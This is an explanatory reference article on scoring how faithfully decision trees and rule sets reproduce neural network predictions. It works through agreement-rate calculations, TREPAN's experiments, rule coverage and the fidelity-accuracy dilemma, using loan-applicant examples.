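# Prediction agreement rate as a measure of how faithfully a rule set or decision tree reproduces a neural network

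## What a global surrogate is and what it means for it to agree with a network

A global surrogate is a readable model, most often a decision tree or a set of if-then rules, built to reproduce the predictions of a trained neural network. Its fidelity is how closely it reproduces them. For networks that classify inputs, researchers usually report fidelity as an agreement rate, the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the network output the same label.

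### Networks, trees and rules

A classifier takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The inputs are numbers, such as the applicant's debt as a percentage of yearly income and years in the current job, and the label is either "default" or "repay". The lender fits the classifier to past loans with known outcomes, then tries it on other loans, called the test inputs.

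A neural network is a kind of classifier made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the known cases. The trained network can predict well and still be almost impossible for a person to understand. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) trained a network to predict whether a molecule inhibits a certain enzyme in human metabolism. Its inputs were ten properties familiar to chemists, such as molecular weight and the number of rings, but it turned them into a label through five hidden layers with 91,456 adjustable parameters.

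A decision tree assigns a label through a short series of tests. A small tree for the lender might first label applicants "default" if their debt is above 40 percent of their income. Of the remaining applicants, it would label those who have been in their job for less than a year "default" and everyone else "repay". A loan officer can follow an application through this tree by hand and see which tests determined the label.

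A rule set expresses the same kind of knowledge as separate statements: IF debt is above 30 percent AND the job is less than two years old, THEN "default"; IF debt is above 60 percent, THEN "default"; OTHERWISE "repay". The last rule has no condition and applies to every case the other rules don't cover. Trees convert easily into rules because each path from the top of a tree to an end point becomes one rule.

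People want global surrogates mainly because someone is accountable for a network's decisions. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) point to health care, finance and law, where a professional may have to explain a decision even if software suggested it. With a readable copy of the network, that person can look for kinds of input that the network gets wrong, or for correct predictions made on an unethical basis. People can also use surrogates to compare two networks that do the same job.

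Johansson and colleagues describe another use, in which the extracted model replaces the network in making predictions. The idea is that a well-trained network has smoothed out irregularities in the data, so a tree fitted to the network's labels may predict better than one fitted to the original labels. Accuracy matters most for this use, but it can conflict with fidelity, which matters most when the extracted model is meant to explain the network.

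### Closed-box and weight-reading extraction

The simplest way to build a surrogate uses only the network's inputs and predictions, not its internal workings. *ReasonX* (2026) gives a short code example that trains a network, collects the labels it predicts for the training inputs, and fits a decision tree at most three levels deep to those labels instead of the original ones. The same substitution works with more elaborate learners, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) proposes it for solvers that search for optimal trees and rule lists. The literature calls this approach "pedagogical", with the network as teacher. An early and much-cited example is TREPAN, the tree-growing algorithm that Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995).

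Methods that work from the network's own parameters are called decompositional. One example is DeepRED, which extracts intermediate rules layer by layer and uses decision trees to describe what the hidden layers do (reviewed in *Bern2Edge*, 2026).

According to Johansson and colleagues, open-box methods, which read the network's weights, often reach perfect fidelity by design, but the resulting model may be very complex and the method suits only one type of network. A closed-box method works on any classifier but doesn't guarantee fidelity on new inputs, so its fidelity has to be measured. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) notes that weight-reading methods typically work only on very small networks, because the space they search grows exponentially with the number of input attributes.

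Ciatto and colleagues reviewed 132 extraction methods, nearly half of them closed-box. They found runnable software for only 27, and only 10 of those came as reusable libraries. Someone who needs a surrogate today will therefore probably fit an ordinary tree to the network's labels, as in the *ReasonX* example.

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two approaches. It studthe language models fine-tuned to classify short texts, for instance as toxic or not. Its method reads the model's internal activations and translates them into switches named after words, such as "worse" or "amazing", which can be on even when the word is absent from the text. It then fits a compact rule over a few of these switches to the model's predicted labels. Across six two-label tasks, a rule with one switch matched the model on an average of 76.7 percent of held-out texts, and a rule with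 16 switches matched it on 88.8 percent. Always giving the more common label would have matched between 50.0 and 57.2 percent, depending on the task. The agreement rate compares only final labels, so it applies equally to closed-box and weight-reading methods.

### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate has to match the network over the whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate only has to match it near one case. The lender would build a local surrogate for a particular loan applicant by generating many slightly altered versions of the application, collecting the network's label for each, and fitting a small model to the results. The explanation holds for that applicant and perhaps for very similar ones. LIME is the best-known method of this kind.

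Local and global surrogates fail in different ways. Suppose the network weighs debt heavily for young applicants and hardly at all for older ones. In a local surrogate for a 25-year-old, debt would be decisive, which is accurate for that applicant but not for the network as a whole. A small global tree might use one debt threshold for everyone and so fit neither group well. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes in the model's behaviour, as the tree does here.

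Local and global surrogates are also tested on different inputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores each local surrogate on artificial variations of a single case, whereas a global surrogate needs test inputs from the whole range of inputs. A local fidelity of 95 percent is therefore not comparable to a global fidelity of 95 percent, though papers may call both "fidelity".

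### The agreement rate and the agreement table

Write N(x) for the label that the network gives to input x, S(x) for the surrogate's label and y(x) for the true one. With n test inputs, the agreement rate is

F = (1/n) × (number of test inputs with S(x) = N(x)).

Accuracy has the same form but compares a model with the truth:

Accuracy of the network = (1/n) × (number of test inputs with N(x) = y(x))

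Accuracy of the surrogate = (1/n) × (number of test inputs with S(x) = y(x)).

F does not use the true label. In the enzyme study, the network was 76.4 percent accurate and the tree extracted from it was 71.8 percent accurate, but these figures do not determine how often the two gave the same label.

Ten invented loan applications show the difference. The surrogate is the small tree from above, which splits at 40 percent debt and one year in the job, so readers can check its column by hand.

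| Applicant | Debt (% of income) | Years in job | Network | Surrogate | What happened | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 6 | default | default | default | a |
| 2 | 48 | 3 | default | default | repay | a |
| 3 | 20 | 0.5 | default | default | default | a |
| 4 | 38 | 2 | default | repay | default | b |
| 5 | 36 | 1.5 | default | repay | default | b |
| 6 | 45 | 12 | repay | default | repay | c |
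| 7 | 25 | 4 | repay | repay | repay | d |
| 8 | 30 | 15 | repay | repay | default | d |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | repay | repay | repay | d |
| 10 | 15 | 6 | repay | repay | repay | d |

The last column shows which of the four cells of an agreement table each case belongs to, with "default" as the positive label. Cell a holds the cases that both models label positive, b those that only the network labels positive, c those that only the surrogate labels positive, and d those that neither labels positive.

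| | Surrogate: default | Surrogate: repay |
|---|---|---|
| Network: default | a = 3 | b = 2 |
| Network: repay | c = 1 | d = 4 |

The models agree in cells a and d, so

F = (a + d)/n = (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7.

The network's accuracy on the same ten cases is 0.8, since it is wrong only about applicants 2 and 8. The surrogate is wrong about those two and also about 4, 5 and 6, so its accuracy is 0.5. Applicants 2 and 8 rightly count in favour of the surrogate's fidelity, because a faithful copy reproduces the network's mistakes too.

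The table also includes information that F leaves out. Each row total is the number of times the network predicts that label, and each column total is the same count for the surrogate. The network predicts "default" for a + b = 5 applicants, a share of 0.5, and the surrogate does so for a + c = 4, a share of 0.4. If all three disagreements fell in cell b, the agreement rate would still be 0.7, but the surrogate would miss three of the network's six "default" predictions instead of two of five. With more than two labels, the table has one row and one column per label, and F is the sum of the diagonal divided by n.

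The tree and the network disagree on applicants 4, 5 and 6. Applicants 4 and 5 have debts just under the tree's threshold and fairly new jobs, while applicant 6 is over the threshold but has held the same job for twelve years. The network may be weighing debt against job security, which a tree with one fixed debt threshold cannot do. Three cases are too few to establish this, but they suggest where to add a test to the tree.

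### The definition in current use

This way of scoring a surrogate is old and still standard. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. The measures in one group, "output faithfulness", compare a surrogate's outputs with those of the original model, and the group's 34 references go back to 1995. DFKI, the German research centre behind the review, has the same entry in an online catalogue. The group includes the F1-score, mean squared error and several other measures as well as the agreement rate, so a reported "fidelity 0.9" is ambiguous without a formula.

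Authors who give a formula for classifiers tend to use the one above. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, define surrogate fidelity as the number of matching labels divided by n. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts rules from collections of decision trees, uses the fraction of test observations on which the rules and the original model make the same "hard" prediction, meaning the final label rather than its probability. Gao and colleagues use the same fraction. When the model outputs a number instead of a label, researchers usually score the surrogate with R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) does this for predicted log-odds.

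The terminology is less settled than the formula. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reserves "accuracy of the surrogate model" for performance on the original task and uses "fidelity" for the match with the explained model. Software does not always follow this distinction. In Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.explainability.metrics.surrogate._classification*, the fidelity function is a single call to a standard accuracy routine, with the network's predictions in place of the true labels. A summary function in the same file labels the comparison between surrogate and network "Surrogate Accuracy".

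The file also contains a measure called accuracy degradation, which does use the true labels. It divides the difference between the two models' accuracies by their average. For the ten loan applications, that gives (0.8 − 0.5)/0.65, or about 0.46, which doesn't directly measure agreement. The safest way to check any such figure is to see which two lists of labels were used to calculate it.

Holistic AI's summary function scores the surrogate on the same inputs used to build it, so the result shows how well the tree fits the cases it learned from. To get the agreement rate on test inputs that the surrogate has not seen, a user has to call the fidelity function separately with both models' predictions for those inputs.

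## Choosing test inputs and computing the rate: the TREPAN experiments

When Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN in the mid-1990s, they had to choose which inputs to score a surrogate on. The algorithm is now mostly of historical interest, though researchers still compare newer methods with it in published work. Its experiments remain useful because TREPAN grows its trees partly on artificial inputs, and *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) examines how different kinds of artificial input affect the tree's fidelity.

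### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN is a closed-box method that uses the network as an oracle to label any input. It first has the network relabel the training inputs, as in the *ReasonX* example.

An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as it works down the tree, because every split divides the remaining cases. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by generating artificial inputs, which the network labels. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 inputs at a node before choosing a test there, so if 40 loan applications reached a node, TREPAN would generate another 960. Each generated application has to satisfy the tests on the path to that node. On the branch for debts of 40 percent or less, for example, TREPAN generates only applications with debts in that range.

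TREPAN generates these inputs one feature at a time, based on how each feature is distributed in the training data. If a feature has only a few possible values, TREPAN draws each value as often as it occurs in the training set. For a continuous feature, it places a small bell curve over every observed value, adds the curves up and draws from the result. This ignores any relation between features, so an invented applicant could be 22 years old with 25 years in the current job. The thesis version of TREPAN re-estimates the distributions at a lower node if the training cases there differ significantly from those higher up, which recovers some of these relations.

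Most tree learners finish one branch before they start on the next. TREPAN instead splits the node with the most fidelity to gain. It scores a node N by

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)),

where reach(N) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at N, and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree currently gives the network's label. Suppose 60 percent of applications reach one node, where the tree matches the network 95 percent of the time, and 10 percent reach another, where it matches 60 percent of the time. The scores are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN splits the node with fewer applications first. Each score is the share of all inputs that arrive at that node and get the wrong label there, "wrong" meaning different from the network's. Added up over all the end points of the tree, the scores equal 1 − F on the inputs that TREPAN used for growing it.

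A test in a TREPAN tree can be an m-of-n test, which lists n conditions and succeeds if at least m of them hold. For the lender, a test might require at least two of these three conditions: debt above 40 percent of income, less than a year in the job, and a missed payment in the past year. An ordinary tree needs several nodes to express the same test. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It continues as long as the test gets better at separating the network's labels.

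TREPAN makes a node an end point once it can establish, at a chosen confidence level, that nearly all the inputs reaching the node get the same label from the network. If there have been no exceptions so far, this requires z²(1 − ε)/ε inputs, where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions and z depends on the confidence level. For ε = 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, z is 1.645, so 52 inputs are needed. Growth also stops when the tree reaches a limit on internal nodes (the nodes that hold a test), which the user sets according to how large a tree people can be expected to read.

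Because TREPAN expands one node at a time, a run produces a series of increasingly large trees. For the thesis, Craven set aside 10 percent of the training data and kept the tree that best matched the network on that data.

### Agreement on six tasks

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts), recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting US House members' party from their votes. In the thesis, Craven added two more tasks, placing the stress in English words (NETtalk) and diagnosing faults in local telephone lines. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. The exception was the telephone task, which used an ensemble of twenty networks and combined their predictions with a weighting scheme.

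For most tasks, the researchers divided the cases into ten parts and used each part once to test a network and a tree built from the other nine. They used four parts for protein coding. The figures in the table are therefore average percentages over test cases that neither model had seen.

| Task (cases) | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy, paper | Fidelity, paper | Tree accuracy, thesis | Fidelity, thesis |
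|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 84.5 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| Promoters (468) | 90.6 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Protein coding (20,000) | 94.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Voting (435) | 92.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| NETtalk (5,438) | 87.2 | – | – | 83.9 | 91.0 |
| Telephone faults (2,686) | 65.3 | – | – | 63.3 | 89.3 |

The trees matched their networks on roughly nine cases in ten. Since the telephone ensemble was right on only 65.3 percent of cases, its tree must have reproduced many of the ensemble's errors. C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows trees from the true labels, was less accurate than TREPAN on all six tasks. On heart disease, C4.5's accuracy was 71.0 percent in the paper and 74.6 percent in the thesis.

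For the thesis, Craven raised the minimum number of inputs per node from the paper's 1,000 to 10,000 and the size limit from 15 internal nodes to 31, used the set-aside training data to pick the tree, and widened the search for m-of-n tests. Fidelity rose by 0.9 to 3.4 points on all four tasks that the paper and thesis shared. Because he made these changes together, it is impossible to tell which ones raised fidelity.

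The trees also became harder to read. On the promoter task, where fidelity rose most, the average number of internal nodes rose only from 9.2 to 11.7, but the number of conditions in them rose from 23.8 to 105.5. Craven also tried TREPAN without m-of-n tests, and on promoters a tree with a single m-of-n test matched the network more often than much larger trees that tested one feature at a time. On NETtalk, fidelity kept rising as the trees grew, so the 91.0 percent in the table is partly due to the limit on tree size.

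The agreement rates for the smaller datasets are fairly coarse. Each test part of the heart data has about 30 patients, so a single disagreement changes the rate for that part by more than three percentage points. Averaging over the ten parts helps, but the whole dataset has only 303 patients.

### Why Craven used held-out real cases

Craven gives two reasons for measuring fidelity on held-out real cases. TREPAN had no access to these cases while it grew the tree, so the estimate is unbiased. The cases also come from the distribution of data in the field, so each kind of input counts as often as it occurs.

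Measuring agreement on the same inputs used to build the surrogate can bias the rate by a large amount. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, trained networks on 70 percent of each of eight datasets, then built surrogates from the remaining cases and the networks' labels for them. The plain decision tree in their comparison had a fidelity of 1.000 on every dataset, including abalone, which has 29 different labels, with no variation over 100 runs. A perfect score would be expected if a tree can keep splitting until it gives each case it learned from the network's label. For the wave-form data this took about 175 rules for 1,500 cases. The score doesn't measure how often the tree would match the network on new cases.

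Kopanja and colleagues also added random noise to the inputs. On the yeast data, only about 13 percent of the tree's labels then stayed the same. This suggests that the tree had fitted individual cases very closely, although the noise may have changed the network's labels too.

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) kept training and test inputs separate. Its method aims for rules that match the model on as many training cases as possible. On test cases, agreement was above 99 percent for small tables of data on irises, breast cancer and divorce, above 96 percent for networks that read handwritten digits, and 93.06 percent for a network that distinguishes happy faces from others. Agreement on the training cases would have been close to 100 percent for every task, which would have hidden these differences.

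The same bias arises, usually more mildly, when someone builds many surrogates and reports the one with the highest score. Craven dealt with this in a study of a network that predicts exchange rates. He ran TREPAN with several settings, chose among the resulting trees by their fidelity on one set of days, and measured the chosen tree's fidelity on a different set. Anyone choosing among trees of depth three, four and five also needs separate inputs for the final measurement, because the best tree's lead is partly due to luck.

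Held-out inputs are easier to find for measuring fidelity than for measuring accuracy, because F does not use the true labels. The lender can run both models on this month's applications years before anyone knows who will repay. Craven notes that fields such as molecular biology have plenty of real cases with unknown labels, and suggests using them to grow the tree. They could equally well be used to test it, as long as no case is used for both.

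Craven's other reason, the frequency of inputs, can change the rate even if the surrogate stays exactly the same. Suppose the lender's tree matches the network on 98 percent of applicants with ordinary incomes and on 60 percent of those with very high ones. If 5 percent of real applicants have very high incomes, the agreement rate is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.961.

If someone instead generates test applicants so that half of them have very high incomes, the rate is

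0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79.

Both figures are correct for the inputs used to compute them. The 96.1 percent figure is the relevant one for describing how the network treats the lender's customers. Someone concerned about rich applicants in particular should look directly at the 60 percent figure.

### Artificial inputs

Craven tested the effect of the artificial inputs by changing or removing them and regrowing the trees. He scored every variant on real held-out cases, so the results compare the quality of the trees and don't show how the choice of test inputs changes a given tree's score.

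One variant of TREPAN ignored the training distributions and drew each feature's value uniformly from its possible values when making queries. Fidelity fell considerably in three of the six tasks: heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults, with the largest drop in telephone faults. TREPAN was using its limited number of nodes on regions where real cases rarely occur. If Craven had also drawn the test inputs uniformly, the variant's trees might well have scored higher on fidelity than the originals, since they would have been tested on the kind of input they were grown for.

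Another variant used no artificial inputs, only the training cases labelled by the network. This lowered fidelity on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. On heart disease and promoters, the trees often matched the network less well as they grew, which is typical of a learner that has too little data. Fidelity changed little on voting and protein coding. The protein task has 20,000 cases, so artificial inputs were less necessary there.

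On telephone faults, dropping the artificial inputs made the trees considerably better. Craven attributes this to the many features in this task that depend on one another. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it produced combinations that do not occur on real telephone lines, and the tree used tests to reproduce the ensemble's predictions for them. Re-estimating the distributions at lower nodes was supposed to reduce this problem, but it made almost no difference across the six tasks.

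The telephone result shows a risk of testing a surrogate on synthetic data, which may be necessary when, for example, privacy rules make the real data unavailable. A generator can reproduce the distribution of each feature perfectly and still produce impossible cases. The network labels these cases anyway, but a telephone engineer has little reason to care whether the surrogate gives them the same labels. The resulting rate can be too low if the surrogate fits the real cases well, or too high if the synthetic cases are easy.

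Uniform test inputs can still be useful. Craven considers uniform sampling reasonable if the goal is a description that is equally faithful everywhere, including in regions with few real cases, which a safety engineer might want. The report should then say how the inputs were generated and give the resulting agreement rate in addition to the held-out rate.

Craven also compared growing the tree best-first with growing it a whole level at a time. Trees of a given size had nearly the same fidelity either way on all six tasks. The main benefit of best-first growth was finer control over the size of the tree.

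### Elevators and exchange rates

In two further experiments, Craven looked at where the trees and networks disagreed. One used a network that Crites and Barto had trained to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. In each situation, the network estimated the long-run value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing, and picked the action with the higher value. Craven ran it for 30 simulated hours with only downward traffic and grew a tree with only four internal nodes from the resulting 16,623 situations and choices.

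Craven then tested the tree on three new runs of 30 hours each. It chose the same action as the network in 89.4 percent of situations with downward traffic only, 90.8 percent with traffic in both directions, and 91.9 percent with twice as much upward traffic. The tree had learned from downward traffic alone, so agreement could easily have been lower on the other patterns, but it was slightly higher. Finding this out required testing each pattern separately. The lender could likewise run separate tests on applications from different years or regions.

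The disagreements clustered where the network valued the two actions almost equally. When the network clearly preferred one action, the tree nearly always chose it too. Craven suggests adding a third label, "either", for such a network, so that the tree would show where the network has no strong preference. The plain agreement rate gives disagreements on near-ties the same weight as those where the network clearly preferred the other action. Whether that is appropriate depends on the consequences of a wrong action.

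The exchange-rate network predicts how far the rate between the US dollar and the German mark will move the next day. Craven had TREPAN reproduce only the direction, up or down. The first test in the tree brought fidelity to nearly 80 percent, and further tests barely improved it. Despite this seemingly low fidelity, the tree's profits and losses closely followed the network's when Craven simulated trading on the predictions over the 216 test days. The best tree that a conventional algorithm learned directly from the data earned about ten percentage points less.

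The explanation is much the same as for the elevators. Most of the network's predictions were close to zero, so a tiny difference could turn "up" into "down". The tree was more reliable on days for which the network predicted a large move. The trading result supports Craven's reading of the disagreements, but 216 days of a single currency pair is a small test, and two strategies can earn similar amounts over one period partly by chance. It doesn't establish that 80 percent agreement is generally good enough.

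Both cases are reasons to save the network's scores along with its labels. If the lender's network outputs a probability of default and converts it to a label using a threshold of 0.5, disagreements at 0.49 and 0.52 are near-ties, while a disagreement at 0.95 means the tree has missed something that strongly affects the network's output.

### Inputs that no rule covers

A decision tree labels every input, because every input reaches a leaf. Craven lists this as an advantage of trees over rule sets, which may have no rule that applies to some inputs. Whoever computes the agreement rate must then decide how to handle those inputs, and that choice can affect the rate more than the quality of the rules does.

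Of the ten applicants in the lender example at the beginning of this reference, only applicant 5 meets the conditions of the first rule (debt above 30 percent and less than two years in the job), and nobody meets that of the second (debt above 60 percent). The first rule and the network both label applicant 5 "default". The last rule, known as a fallback or default rule, labels the other nine "repay", which matches the network for applicants 6 to 10. The fallback rule therefore produces five of the six matches.

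| Treatment of the nine other applicants | Matches | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fallback labels them "repay" | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| No fallback; they count as disagreements | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| No fallback; the calculation leaves them out | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The same two rules thus have an agreement rate of 10, 60 or 100 percent. The 100 percent is the most misleading because it is based on one applicant. The 60 percent fairly measures how well the whole rule set stands in for the network, but five of its six matches come from the fallback, a rule without conditions that explains nothing about those applicants. A fallback usually predicts the most common label, so it can produce many such matches.

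Kopanja and colleagues compute fidelity over all inputs, so an uncovered input counts against the rules. They separately report the share of inputs covered, which they call "completeness". Their results for REFNE, an older method that allows at most three conditions per rule, show why both numbers are necessary. On the page-blocks dataset, its rules covered 35.3 percent of all inputs and matched the network on 34.3 percent, or about 97 percent of those they covered. On the yeast dataset, they covered 28.7 percent and matched on 13.4 percent, less than half of those they covered. On the mushroom dataset, REFNE found no rules, so coverage and fidelity were both zero.

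In *Fidex and FidexGlo*, several rules with different labels can apply to one input. Bologna and colleagues then keep the rules that give the model's label and discard the others. This is reasonable for explaining a prediction that the model has already made, but it raises two further problems. A conflict can never count as a disagreement if one of the rules has the model's label, and nobody could use the rules without the model. Measuring how well the rules work alone would require settling conflicts without the model, such as by a fixed order of rules.

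Some test inputs also triggered no rule. In one experiment, Bologna and colleagues sped up the search for rules by having it skip a random share of the features and thresholds. When it skipped 99 percent, the highest share they tried, the rules for one type of model covered only 40.9 percent of the test inputs, compared with over 95 percent at the other settings. Fidelity stayed about the same, so the uncovered inputs can't have counted as disagreements. If they had, fidelity could not have exceeded 40.9 percent.

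When an input has no suitable rule, Bologna and colleagues propose building a new local rule for it, which their method can always do. This would help a user who needs an explanation for one case. But the new rule should not count toward the fidelity of the global rule set, because a rule built once the model's answer is known will naturally agree with it.

Reporting the coverage of each rule can also help. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) defines a rule's coverage as the share of test inputs that satisfy its conditions, and its confidence as the share of those inputs to which the model gives the rule's label. If no test input satisfies the rule, its confidence is undefined. This is true of the lender's second rule because none of the ten applicants has a debt above 60 percent, so the test data can neither support nor refute it.

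### Computing the rate

For a surrogate that should describe how a network treats real cases, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Before building the surrogate, set aside real inputs from the population that the network serves. Set aside a further batch if the size or settings of the surrogate are still open, and use only that batch to choose them.
2. Build the surrogate and make no more changes to it. Run both models on the test inputs, in the same order, and save the two labels for each input. Save the network's score as well if it has one.
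3. Enter the pairs in an agreement table. If a rule set has no fallback, add a column for inputs that get no label from it.
4. Add up the cells in which the labels match and divide by the total number of test inputs, including those in the extra column.
5. Next to the rate, state the number of test inputs and where they came from, the share that no rule covers, and the share that only the fallback covers.

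Without its fallback, the lender's rule set would give this table:

| | Rules: default | Rules: repay | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: default | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Network: repay | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agreement rate is 1/10, and the last column shows that the problem is coverage. The rules make no prediction for nine of the ten applicants and agree with the network on the other one. A different rule set could have the same rate because it contradicts the network on nine applicants, which would call for a different remedy.

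In step 2, if the network receives standardised inputs and the tree receives the original ones, both must come from the same row of data. If the network gives probabilities, its labels should use the threshold that applies in practice. For example, a lender that rejects applicants at a 20 percent probability of default should use that threshold, because a different one could produce labels that don't match the lender's actual decisions.

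### How recent papers do it

The better recent papers follow roughly this procedure. Gao and colleagues chose the switches and fit the rules on one part of the data, froze both, and measured agreement on a separate part. The rules normally need the language model's internal activations. To test whether they could work without the model, Gao and colleagues trained a small text reader to predict the switches from the text alone, without changing the rules. Agreement with the original model was 91.1 percent, or 93.3 percent when the reader also learned from the model's predictions during training. *RCProb* also uses outer test data, which played no part in building the rules, and it counts the fallback as a rule when reporting the size of a rule set.

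Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, extract rules from a neural network that labels the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They fit one shallow tree per label to the network's predictions and report the fidelity of the resulting rules. Because each label has its own tree, a node could in principle receive two labels or none, so the fidelity also depends on how such nodes are counted.

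Other papers measure accuracy instead of agreement. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) infers high fidelity because the network and the extracted rules have similar accuracies, for example 96.3 and 94 percent. Similar accuracies don't establish fidelity, because the rules and the network might make their mistakes on different inputs. *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves rule sets to imitate networks on clinical data, also reports accuracy, both on familiar data and on data from outside the training distribution. On the unfamiliar data the rules were more accurate than the network, which makes them more useful for prediction but also means that they disagreed with the network on some inputs.

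According to *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), the literature often uses "fidelity" and "completeness" to mean how well rules fit the training data rather than the network.

Some models don't require test inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a result by Vidal and Schiffer (2020), who showed how to turn any random forest or boosted collection of trees into a single tree that gives the same label for every possible input, so the agreement rate is always 100 percent. However, the single tree may be too large to read, and checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given collection is computationally hard in general. For neural networks, researchers usually have to count matches on a sample of inputs.

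TREPAN now appears mainly as a baseline. In the comparison by Kopanja and colleagues, its fidelity ranged from 0.409 on yeast to 0.988 on mushrooms, well below that of the plain decision tree on most datasets. But their version produced around 1,500 rules on average for every dataset, with about 19 conditions each. The credit data had only 300 cases, so that is about five rules per case. Craven's trees had between 9 and 26 internal nodes on average, so these fidelity figures are weak evidence about TREPAN as Craven ran it.

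## Fidelity and accuracy: which one to score, and how they constrain each other

Researchers who extract rules from networks often report both fidelity and accuracy, as Craven and Shavlik did for TREPAN. The two measures can conflict, so someone choosing between a more faithful surrogate and a more accurate one has to decide which measure matters more.

### Four criteria for extracted rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria for judging the rules that a method extracts from a network. Two of them are fidelity and accuracy, and the others are:

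- Consistency: whether rules from different training sessions give the same labels to the test inputs.
- Comprehensibility: how easily a person can read the rules, which researchers usually judge by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Consistency is probably the least familiar of these. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's criterion requires the trees extracted from separate trainings of a network to give the same labels. Suppose the lender trains its network twice, on different halves of its past loans, and extracts a tree each time. If the two trees give different labels to 15 percent of the test applicants, an explanation based on either tree depends partly on which half of the loans the network was trained on. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), which presents a way to train networks to behave like small trees, compares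 the structure of the trees. This is a stricter check, because trees with different tests can still give the same labels. With strong pressure towards small trees, seven of ten runs from random starting points produced trees with exactly the same structure. With weak pressure, the trees varied widely.

Craven added the criteria that the extraction method itself should work on large networks and should not require a special type of network or training.

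### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that fidelity and accuracy should never both be used to judge the same rules. The problem had arisen with a method that Zhou and two colleagues published in 2003. One configuration extracted rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another produced moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The four criteria provided no basis for choosing between them.

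Zhou's argument starts from a single test input that the network gets wrong. For that input, the rules can give the network's label, which counts toward fidelity, or the true label, which counts toward accuracy, but not both. When there are more than two labels, the rules can also give a third one, which counts toward neither. So if the network makes any mistakes on the test inputs, no rule set can score 100 percent on both measures.

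Several research groups found that the rules they extracted were more accurate than the original networks. Zhou points out that raising the fidelity of such rules to 100 percent would lower their accuracy to the network's.

According to Zhou, the dilemma arises because researchers confuse two goals. In "rule extraction using neural networks", the goal is an accurate, readable model, and the network is only a tool for getting one. Zhou considers this the main goal of the field and thinks fidelity has no bearing on it. In "rule extraction for neural networks", the goal is to understand the network, so fidelity is essential and accuracy is irrelevant. Rules more accurate than the network are a drawback here, because they don't show how the network works. Consistency and comprehensibility matter for both goals.

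Suppose the lender's network wrongly predicts "default" for many applicants who have just moved to a better job. A tree meant to replace the network should label these applicants "repay", but a tree meant to show a regulator what the network does should label them "default", because otherwise it would hide the error.

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) applies the same argument to current research on explaining AI systems. Fidelity and accuracy stop conflicting only if the opaque model solves the task perfectly and no other solution is equally good. Bewley sees no coherent compromise between the two goals, yet many researchers still evaluate their models with a mixture of conflicting measures.

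Bewley focuses on agents, which choose a series of actions, such as steering a car. The situations they face usually have no true label, so researchers measure an agent's performance by its total reward or by how often it fails. If a copy of the agent chooses one different action, it ends up in a different situation, and small disagreements can add up. In earlier work, Bewley and colleagues fitted decision trees to the choices of several driving programs. The largest trees predicted the choices in unseen test data with more than 99.9 percent accuracy, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. Bewley also cites a tree that Coppens and colleagues trained to imitate an agent playing a Mario game. Its reward levelled off about 30 percent below the agent's, and doubling the tree's size didn't help.

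For agents, a researcher can compute the agreement rate on the situations that the original agent reaches, on those that its copy reaches, or on situations selected as especially important. Bewley considers the original agent's situations the obvious default when the goal is to explain that agent.

### How accuracy limits the agreement rate

Zhou's argument concerns one input at a time. Adding up over all the test inputs shows how far apart fidelity and accuracy can be. Every test input belongs to one of five groups, and the letters stand for each group's share of the total:

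- p: both models are right
- q: only the network is right
- r: only the surrogate is right
- v: both are wrong and give the same label
- w: both are wrong and give different labels

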